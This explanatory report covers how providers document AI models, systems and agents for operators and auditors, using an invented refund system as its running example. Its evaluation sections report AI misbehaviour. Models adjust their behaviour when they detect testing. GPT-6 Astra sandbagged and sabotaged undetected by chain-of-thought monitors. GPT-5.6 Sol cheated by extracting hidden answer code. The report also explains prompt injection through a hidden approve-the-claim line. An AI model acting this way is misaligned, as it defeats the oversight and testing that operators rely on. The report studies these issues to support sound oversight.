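# AI System Documentation: What Operators and Auditors Must Be Told

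## Who reads AI documentation and what they need to know

AI system documentation is the set of written records that describe an AI model or system to people who did not build it. They cover what the product is for, how its makers tested it, where it fails and who answers for it. Many organisations buy the AI they use from someone else, and the people who check it often become involved even later. Both groups depend on the records because watching a system run shows only how it handles the inputs it receives, not what its makers intended or what they never tested.

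### Models, systems and agents

A model is a large set of numbers produced by training, with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a customer's message, into an output, such as a reply. A system is one or more models together with everything that makes them usable, such as standing instructions, databases they can query, filters on inputs and outputs, and the screen where a person types. Test results for a model do not automatically hold for a system that contains it. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, gives the example of a service that translates speech into another language. Separate models recognise the words, translate them and voice the result, and the customer sees none of these models. The paper points out that safe components can make up an unsafe system, and that engineers can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components.

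An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside it. Researchers define the term differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set four tests instead of offering a definition. A product had to work with little human oversight, break a high-level goal into parts, act on its surroundings, and adapt to new or loosely specified tasks. In practice, it had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to write to a computer as well as read from it. These tests suit a survey of general-purpose products, but they are too strict for deciding what to document, because a program that only issues refunds would fail the adaptability test even though it moves money.

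A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass instructions or results to one another. A hypothetical shoe retailer uses three agents to handle refunds. An intake agent reads and sorts customers' messages, a decision agent compares each order with the returns policy and approves or refuses the claim, and a payment agent sends the money. The retailer bought the system from a software firm, which built it on a model from an AI laboratory.

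### Provider, operator and auditor

The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI model or system; US state laws call it the developer. In the refund example, the laboratory is the provider of the model and the software firm is the provider of the system. The operator, here the retailer, is the organisation or person that runs the system and is accountable for its use. An auditor is a person or body that tests claims about the system against evidence and is independent of those who built and run it.

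The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines 68 terms, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A firm that builds a system around its own or another company's model is a "downstream provider". A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority and corresponds to the operator in this report. The nearest term to auditor is "conformity assessment body", a third party that tests, certifies and inspects. Its job is narrower than an auditor's because conformity assessment covers only the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

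"Operator" itself needs care. In the Act it is an umbrella term for six parties: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains the purpose: legislators can write common provisions for everyone in the supply chain and still give each party separate duties. A contract that obliges "the operator" to keep logs could therefore bind the retailer alone or the software firm as well, depending on whose dictionary the lawyers used. (The Commission's wording predates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, so anyone drafting such a contract should check the amended text.)

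"Operator" has other meanings in AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products. If the laboratory in the example were Anthropic, the software firm would be the operator and the retailer might not be. The label depends on a party's role in the conversation, so an instance of Claude that sends instructions to other instances acts as their operator or user. Software can therefore be an operator in Anthropic's sense, but it cannot be held responsible for how a system is used. Staufer and colleagues cite a scale of autonomy on which "operator" is one of five roles for the human user, alongside collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" was also the name of a web-browsing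 agent that OpenAI announced in *Introducing Operator* (2025) and merged into ChatGPT in July 2025.

### From datasheets to agent cards

The document formats now in use go back to three proposals from 2018. In March, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset carry a document on why and how its makers assembled it, like the sheet that accompanies every electronic component. In August, the IBM team proposed FactSheets for finished AI services, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product based on its own tests. In October, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), including Gebru, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that trained models have a record of one to two pages, with test results broken down by groups of people and conditions of use. Datasheets and model cards both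 caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has adopted the model card. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. System cards describe a model as deployed, with its risks and the measures against them. Formats for agents are newer and less settled. Staufer and colleagues knew of nothing comparable beyond the agent cards in their own index and its 2024 predecessor, although Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, had by then proposed a machine-readable file of what a deployed agent must and must not do. That is one author's proposal, and it sets rules for a product, whereas the older formats only describe one.

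### Three kinds of opacity

People who complain that an AI system lacks transparency may mean any of three things. They may mean that nobody can trace how the model reaches an output, that the system's maker is withholding facts about it, or that nobody ever wrote the relevant facts down.

Unexplained reasoning is known as the "black box" problem. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 analysis *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises, traced it to a mismatch between the high-dimensional mathematics of machine learning and reasoning on a human scale. If the decision agent refuses a claim, even an engineer with full access to the model may be unable to explain why, and in that case the documentation cannot explain it either. But the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that commentators overstate the problem, because a company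 can disclose a great deal about even the most inscrutable model. One of their cases supports this. Amazon learned from testing that its CV-screening model put women at a disadvantage, and a company can report a finding like that without explaining any individual score.

Undisclosed facts are different because someone could release them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it, with written warnings, although the court could not verify the method because it was a trade secret. Anyone with statistical training could have assessed the tool if its owner had given them access. Companies defend such secrecy by arguing that rivals would copy the system and that the people it assesses would learn to game it. Cofone and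 Strandburg accept that both risks can be real, but they warn that the same arguments also shield companies that have built biased or careless systems, and they would not accept those arguments on a company's word alone.

Burrell's other two forms of opacity are deliberate concealment and technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the reader lacks the training to follow it. Her list omits facts that were never recorded, which may be the hardest gap to repair afterwards, because a court cannot order a company to hand over a file that never existed. Suppose an engineer at the software firm gave the payment agent a limit of 500 euros per refund and then left. The number is still in a configuration file, but the reason for it is lost. Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets with this problem in mind. They asked dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any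 data and to answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. They opposed automating the process because they wanted creators to reflect on their choices while they could still change them. Mavračić describes a related problem with agents, whose rules are scattered across policy documents, system settings and code comments and become inconsistent over time.

Outside readers cannot tell whether a developer withheld a fact or never recorded it. In their index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent, and "None found" where they had only failed to find public information. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields. For any of these fields, the developer may have run a safety test and kept the result private, run one without keeping a proper record, or not run one.

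Documentation can address undisclosed facts through publication or supervised access, and unrecorded facts if people write them down at the time. It can also help readers who lack training, if the writer keeps them in mind. Arnold and colleagues wanted standard formats partly because they observed that data scientists mostly build AI services while software developers mostly buy them. Documentation does not solve the problem of unexplained reasoning, which can make even a full and honest record misleading. Rost notes that some recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, in which case accurate test results may be a poor guide to how they behave in use. From six cases that he rated alone, he hypothesises that disclosure becomes less effective as systems become more capable than their overseers.

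### What each reader asks

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a model card, from engineers to people affected by a model's outputs, who might use the card to seek a remedy. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) doubt that one report can serve everybody, since some readers care about the model, some about the system and some about the company. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope lists it as a client, so both have a stake in better-targeted reports. Their point still holds, as the refund example shows.

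The operator needs to know what the system may be used for, how it fails and how to stop it. Permitted use depends on the provider's documents, because the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specified in the instructions for use (the information it gives the deployer), the sales material and the technical documentation. Suppose the retailer opens a shop in Poland. The decision agent may well produce fluent Polish even if nobody has checked its judgement in that language. The retailer could run its own trials, and probably should, but only the software firm's records can show whether the firm tested Polish claims or ruled them out.

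An auditor wants to know what the provider and the operator claim, on what evidence, and whether the evidence is complete. Documentation formats do not supply the proof. Gebru and colleagues stated that a datasheet does not verify a dataset's contents, and Arnold and colleagues wanted standard metrics and test conditions because suppliers left to choose their own may pick those that make their service look good. Completeness is harder to judge than accuracy, because a document can be correct in every line and still omit something important. For example, the auditor of the refund system might read its traces, the time-ordered records of what each agent received and did, and find the payment agent paying claims on the approval of a fourth agent. The auditor can tell from the traces that the payments happened, but not whether anyone at the retailer meant the fourth agent to approve refunds.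 To find out, the auditor needs to compare the traces with an agent roster, the list of all agents with their roles and permissions.

The public and the authorities are mostly less involved with the system, and they need to know whether the provider keeps its commitments. Suppose the laboratory has promised to test every new version of its model against instructions hidden in incoming messages, such as a line in a complaint that tells the system to approve the claim. A customer whose refund went to a fraudster can't tell whether the laboratory ran that test on the version now in service, and neither can a regulator who sees only the finished product. Both need a dated test result tied to a version number, but they don't need everything the auditor needs. Cofone and Strandburg propose that companies start by publishing error rates and how outcomes differ across social groups, which they believe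 would reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat. Under their proposal, regulators would demand more wherever those figures look wrong.

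## Writing a model card and a system card

Readers usually find dated test results, with version numbers, in a model card or, for the model as deployed, in a system card. The refund system needs both cards if, for example, the software firm has adapted the laboratory's model to judge claims and then connected it to a payment tool.

### The nine parts of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine parts, which they expected writers to adapt. For each part, the table has two entries about the claims model behind the decision agent, first one that would fit almost any model and then one specific enough for a reader to use or dispute. All the entries are invented.

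| Part | Useless entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | "A state-of-the-art language model" | Version 2.3 of 4 August 2026, the firm's adaptation of the laboratory's model; changes since 2.2; address for error reports |
| Intended use | "Helps retailers serve customers" | Approves or refuses refund claims of up to 500 euros, in English; not for suspected fraud or other languages |
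| Factors | "Performance may vary" | Language, claim value and photo quality matter; we tested only language and value |
| Metrics | "Highly accurate" | Share of valid claims refused and of invalid claims approved, with approval at a score of 0.8 |
| Evaluation data | "An internal test set" | 1,000 claims from March to May 2026; two employees judged each one |
| Training data | "Diverse, high-quality data" | 48,000 past claims from four British shops, 97% in English |
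| Quantitative analyses | "94% correct" | Errors in 4% of 900 English claims and 24% of 100 Polish claims |
| Ethical considerations | "We take fairness seriously" | Wrongful refusals hurt poorer customers most; a person reviews refusals above 100 euros |
| Caveats and recommendations | "Use responsibly" | No tests on dictated messages; retest before opening a shop abroad |

The version number on a model card lets readers match a known fault to the right model, and the developer's name lets them look for conflicts of interest. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies would keep some training techniques secret.

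In the intended-use section, the most valuable entry is often the list of uses that the developer rules out. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card warns against using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged how faces looked and did not know what anyone felt. A reader who knows this reason can also rule out uses the card doesn't list, such as measuring whether shoppers are satisfied.

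The factors are the conditions that might change how well the model works, including the people it deals with, the equipment that captures its input and the surroundings. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to list the factors that ought to matter separately from those they tested, and to explain any difference. A single merged list would hide which relevant factors went untested. The smile card lists skin type, camera and lighting as relevant, but its results cover only gender and age because no public set of smile pictures had labels for the rest.

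The metrics entry should separate kinds of error, because they hurt different people. In the paper's surveillance example, the people running the system want few missed targets, while the people being watched want few false alarms. A refund model costs the customer money when it refuses a valid claim and costs the retailer money when it approves an invalid one. The firm can trade one error for the other by changing the score a claim needs for approval, so an error rate means little unless the card also gives that threshold.

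The writer should explain the choice of evaluation data and include difficult test cases. The smile card lists CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and explains that it was used as a basic proof of concept. The same card describes the model as particularly intended for younger audiences. Celebrity portraits are a doubtful test of that use, and readers can notice the mismatch only because the card contains both facts. The writer should describe the training data in the same detail, but contracts or commercial secrecy may prevent this. In that case, Mitchell and colleagues asked for at least the distribution of groups in the data.

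The ethics and caveats entries are often the vaguest parts of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to state who might be harmed, how likely and serious the harm would be, and what they did about it. Developers who considered these questions but could not answer them should say so in the card. The caveats should name any relevant group missing from the tests. For the smile model, they include the lack of skin-type labels and the use of only two gender categories, male and female.

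### Why results need splitting by group

Suppose the software firm tests its model on 900 English claims and 100 Polish ones. The model misjudges 36 of the English claims (4%) and 24 of the Polish ones (24%), for an overall error rate of 6%. A retailer who reads only "94% correct" cannot tell that the model gets almost one in four Polish claims wrong.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases, which may differ between testing and actual use. It is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of cases: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%. If half the retailer's claims came from Poland, the same model's overall error rate would be 14%. Any operator can repeat this calculation for its own customers if the card gives the error rate for each group.

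The card should also give the group sizes. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, it would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 24 errors in 100 Polish claims, it runs from about 17% to 33%, well above the English interval of about 3% to 5.5%. If the firm had tested only ten Polish claims and found two errors, the interval would run from about 6% to 51%, which is too wide to support any conclusion about Polish except that the firm should test more.

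Splitting results by one characteristic at a time can still hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting "intersectional" results, for combinations of characteristics. They tested the smile model this way and found that its "smiling" classifications were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

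However, combining categories soon leaves too few examples in each group. If the firm divides its 100 Polish claims into four price bands and two age groups, it has about a dozen in each cell. Some splits also need information that a shop should hesitate to collect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that labels for race or gender come from the people themselves, or that the card clearly mark them as someone else's perception. The firm has to choose a few combinations that matter for the intended use and include enough examples of each in its test.

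### What a system card adds

The model card works best for a model with one job. A general-purpose model has no single error rate, and what it will do for a customer depends heavily on the controls around it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, describes the two products as configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An operator could not learn which of these tasks its product would refuse from a record of the underlying model alone.

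A system card therefore has to cover the tools that the model can use, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of what it does. It also reports the safety tests, the decision to release the product and the risk that remains. For the refund system, a useful entry under tools would record that the payment agent can send up to 500 euros per claim to the card used for the purchase, and cannot change the recipient. An entry that said only "secure payment integration" would be useless. The card should specify which filters were on during each safety test, since the firm may want to know how the model behaves both on its own and in the finished product. Readers also need the name or post of the person who approved the release, the evidence that person had and any conditions. The entry on remaining risk is the hardest to write honestly, because the firm has to list known faults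 in a product it is selling.

Developers use the two names loosely. Google DeepMind published its safety tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a "model card", and the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that "model card" was corrected to "system card" on one page. Length is a more practical problem. Mitchell and colleagues had one or two pages in mind, but the system cards among the 22 model and system cards collected from AI companies in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) averaged about 30,700 words. The paper also found that some cards concentrate on capability scores and others on safety or behaviour, so two long documents may share few results that a buyer can compare. A short summary at the front helps if it includes the unfavourable findings.

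### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September with what the company called its most capable broadly deployed model. It opens with a summary of seven findings, which OpenAI also published separately as its *Safety overview*. The first finding concerns the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, under which Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. This level means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI had announced that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. Security companies can plan around that restriction, which is irrelevant to operators such as shoe retailers.

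The retailer should care more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23%, but about two in 1,000 still succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.9979ⁿ, or about 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000. These are not forecasts, because real fraudsters differ from OpenAI's attacking software. But a retailer that receives thousands of messages would be unwise to remove the payment limit because of the 99.79% result. OpenAI did a related calculation for jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its refusals. In one set of tests, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts.

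Operators also need to know which safeguards were on during each test. In the card, OpenAI states that it ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on the model without the filters that protect the public product, but left the protections for minors on when it tested behaviour towards users under 18. The two sets of scores therefore describe different things. OpenAI also warns that it built many of the tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

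The most useful admission in the summary is that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra has more control over that text and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools, but an operator still has good reason to keep its own payment limits and logs.

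Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone with access to Astra can attack it with their own prompt injections, and OpenAI had a security firm, Gray Swan, take part in some of the tests. The claim that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour is based on a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Nobody else can repeat it without those tasks and the flagging rules. Comparisons with older models also need care because, as OpenAI notes, the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

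The card contains almost no information about training data. OpenAI states that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The section names no dataset and gives no dates or breakdown by language, so it falls short even of the minimum that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for secret data. A retailer considering Astra for Polish claims could not learn from it how much Polish the training data contained.

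The card has also changed since publication. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests, which look for behaviour against the wishes of users or developers, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A hospital that had compared models in the first two weeks would have used the wrong figures. Readers can trace such errors through the dated change log, and anyone who relies on a card should keep a copy of the version they read.

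### Reporting a test so that others can check it

A test result applies to a particular model under particular conditions, so a reader needs to know the exact model version, the prompt and tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the uncertainty and who ran the test. Headlines rarely include all these details, and two results from 2026 show how misleading a score can be without them.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal by trying things. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes a game to a model and returns the model's moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features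 that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different harnesses and different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is about 36 points with effort at "max" and about 45 at "high". Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, so the harness clearly matters more than the effort setting. In the Standard harness, the drop from 35.2% to 17.5% at the low setting could be chance or a real effect, because ARC Prize gives only one score per setting and no confidence interval.

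ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools, so neither gives the "true" score. The more useful score for an operator is the one from the harness closer to its own product. Comparing scores across the two harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own launch coverage, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Sol, the older model, was also more capable than 7.8% suggests. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds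 of result with clear labels.

Comparisons with people need the same detail. Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and OpenAI's launch announcement quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt repeating this figure. The quotation omits the harness, the Provider Adapter, and how ARC Prize set the baseline. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it, out of about 500 members of the public, so anyone who gave up on a level does not count towards its baseline.

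The scoring rule made an even larger difference when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep working. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, take people between a few minutes and a day.

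Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, and doing so gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, while discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

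There is a case for each treatment. An operator will usually prefer to count cheating as failure, because a program that steals the answer has not done the work. But this may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model for beating the test, which matters to someone worried about what it can break into but reveals little about its programming ability. Discarding the runs avoids scoring them either way, but it still affects the result, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it warns that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

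Readers also need to know on what terms METR worked. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR states that it did not alter its conclusions as a result, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It therefore warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. (What outside evaluators should be able to see is a matter for the auditor's terms of access.)

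Even a full description of a test can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that one test had a limit of a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected the card to say that the test had no limit. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described a change to a test's grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the published scores. Writers can avoid this kind of mistake by copying the settings from the test's logs instead of from the plan.

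A report can be short and still be checkable. For the invented refund test, it could read: "Claims model 2.3, with the standing instructions of 4 August and read-only access to orders, judged each of 1,000 claims once. Two employees had set the correct outcomes beforehand. We counted undecided claims as errors. The model got 36 of 900 English claims wrong (95% interval 2.9% to 5.5%) and 24 of 100 Polish claims wrong (17% to 33%). Our own engineers ran the test." A sales department would most want to omit the last sentence, so buyers should insist on it.

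### STREAM, a checklist for dangerous capabilities

Reports of chemical and biological tests need more than these basics, because the results inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and set out 28 criteria for reporting these tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the test was built and graded, how the testers got the model to perform, the model's scores, the human scores for comparison, and the conclusions. Readers can score a report by giving one point for each criterion it meets in full, half a point for each it meets only at the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

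Several criteria concern what a score would mean. STREAM asks developers to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they set those thresholds before the test. In an invented example, the developer says in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science students, would be strong evidence that the model cannot give expert help in the laboratory. A higher score would only call for further tests. Without a threshold set in advance, a company could see the score and then decide that it was reassuring.

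Another criterion is that the report include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out. A developer that has to withhold more can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues count only information in the report itself, even if a developer has published the rest elsewhere, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. STREAM measures only reporting, so a developer could score well with a poor test as long as readers could tell that it was poor.

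The follow-up *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria tallied, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 more were at best partly met, and 7 were met by none. Counting only each report's best-documented test, the o3 report met at least the minimum for 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report for 11 of 23, and the Gemini report for 5 of 19. The three reports lacked sample questions, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

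The missing details could change how a reader understands a result. For Gemini, Google DeepMind compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how expert the model was. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly equal to them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which made the model look better by comparison. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether it required reasoning or only recall of facts.

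Reed and colleagues chose reports that were already among the most detailed, so the rest of the industry probably did worse at the time. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they concede that others might score some items differently. As a check, two of them usually scored each test separately, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. The study covers only three documents, all more than a year old, so it cannot show how well the cards of autumn 2026 would score.

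### Can readers trust a card that the developer wrote?

Developers write these cards about their own products and choose what to include. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results. McCaslin and colleagues note that, in other industries, Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars and Merck obscured data about the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. An AI developer can also mislead readers without falsifying anything. If it tests for dangerous abilities only with the safeguards on, the results will understate how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed them.

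The best reply is that other people can test a specific claim. In the o3 report, OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of practical problems in virology, and stated that the models had to choose a single answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues explain that the easier format may have hidden the improvement. OpenAI had not acted dishonestly, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. Because the report named the test and the format, others could find out why the results differed, which they could not have done from a sentence like "performs similarly to its predecessor in biology".

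This works less well against omissions, because nobody can rerun a test that a card never mentions. A checklist helps readers notice what is missing, and transparency indices apply the same idea to whole companies. A checklist doesn't help when the developer withholds the test questions or the tested version, as with Anthropic's 33 questions or OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks. The reader then has to trust the developer or an outsider who has seen the details. For Polish claims, the retailer in the refund example can simply ask the software firm for the missing figure before signing the contract, then run a hundred of its own claims through the system to check it.

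## Recording the agents in a multi-agent system

A system card describes a product as a whole, so it may not show what each agent in it can do. Suppose the software firm rebuilds the retailer's refund system with five agents. Intake reads customers' mail and passes each claim to Planner, which now judges claims in place of the old decision agent. Planner has no permissions, but it instructs Records, which reads customer records, and Payments, which issues refunds. Payments instructs Reconciler, which reads and writes the ledger (the shop's accounts). To keep track of this, the retailer needs an agent roster with an entry, or agent card, for each of the five.

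### Why a model card does not describe an agent

All five agents could run on the same version of the laboratory's model and so share one model card, even though Records can only look up customers and Payments can send money. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, lists the model as one of eight components of an agent. The others are instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, controls such as human approval, and logging. The software firm could alter what an agent does by changing any of these seven, and the model card would still be correct.

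IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to do it). A programming agent that can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at every step has a large action-space and little autonomy. One that searches and reads files on its own to diagnose faults, but cannot write to them, has a small action-space and more autonomy. A model card contains neither, because the people who build and run the agent decide both after the laboratory has finished the model. Mavračić compares an agent's rules to an employee's role in an organisation, in that two agents with the same model but different rules will behave differently.

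Who an agent deals with also matters. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in one of IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents internally and gives them as much company information as it can. But when it built an agent called Howard to answer outsiders' questions, it restricted Howard to a specially selected dataset and had employees vet the questions first, precautions that a model card would not show.

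### What to record about each agent

The fields of an agent card fall into ten groups. The entries below are an invented card for Payments.

| Group | Entry for Payments |
|---|---|
| Identity and version | payments-01, version 1.4 of 14 September 2026; has its own login |
| Role and its limits | Pays claims that Planner has approved; does not judge claims or change the amount |
| Accountable owner | The retailer's head of customer service (deputy: finance manager); the software firm does repairs |
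| Model and instructions | Laboratory's model, version 5.2; standing instructions of 14 September; no memory between claims |
| Tools, data and permissions | Issue refunds of up to 500 euros per claim, only to the card used for the purchase; the payment service enforces both limits |
| Instruction links | Takes instructions from Planner; may instruct Reconciler |
| Autonomy and approvals | Acts alone up to 200 euros; a refunds clerk approves larger sums; no answer means no refund |
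| Stopping | Any shift manager can disable the login; a clerk finishes pending refunds by hand |
| Approval and review | Owner approved it on 14 September 2026; next review on 14 December, or after any change to the model, tools or links |
| Retirement | In service; when it retires, cancel the login, update the cards of Planner and Reconciler, keep this card |

Each agent needs its own identity because a trace records only which login performed an action. If Payments and Reconciler shared a login, an auditor who found a wrong ledger entry could not tell which agent made it. IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track all agent identities, and that each agent be able to prove its identity cryptographically. The version number lets the retailer check that it is running the version it approved.

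Each agent's role description should state what the agent must leave to others. IMDA calls an action unauthorised if it falls outside the agent's permitted scope, and nobody can apply that test unless the scope is written down. Writing roles down also helps people notice conflicts between agents. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each may be doing its job correctly, so someone has to decide which prevails and record the decision.

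IMDA allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If it is tied to a supervising agent, the chain still has to end with a person, because software cannot be held accountable for a wrongful refund. Since people leave, it's safer to record a post and a deputy than a single name. The owner can delegate some of the work. PwC Singapore, which uses three agents to draft reports, makes a "use case owner" accountable for responsible use, while a technical team builds and monitors the agents. A roster should list both the owner and the technical team, so that readers know who is responsible and whom to call when something breaks.

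The entry on the model and instructions links the agent to the right model card. It also lets the operator notice changes. IMDA wants a model update to trigger a review, but a retailer that never recorded the old version may not notice the update. The same entry should also cover memory, because an agent that stores sensitive data between sessions could reveal one customer's details while handling another's claim.

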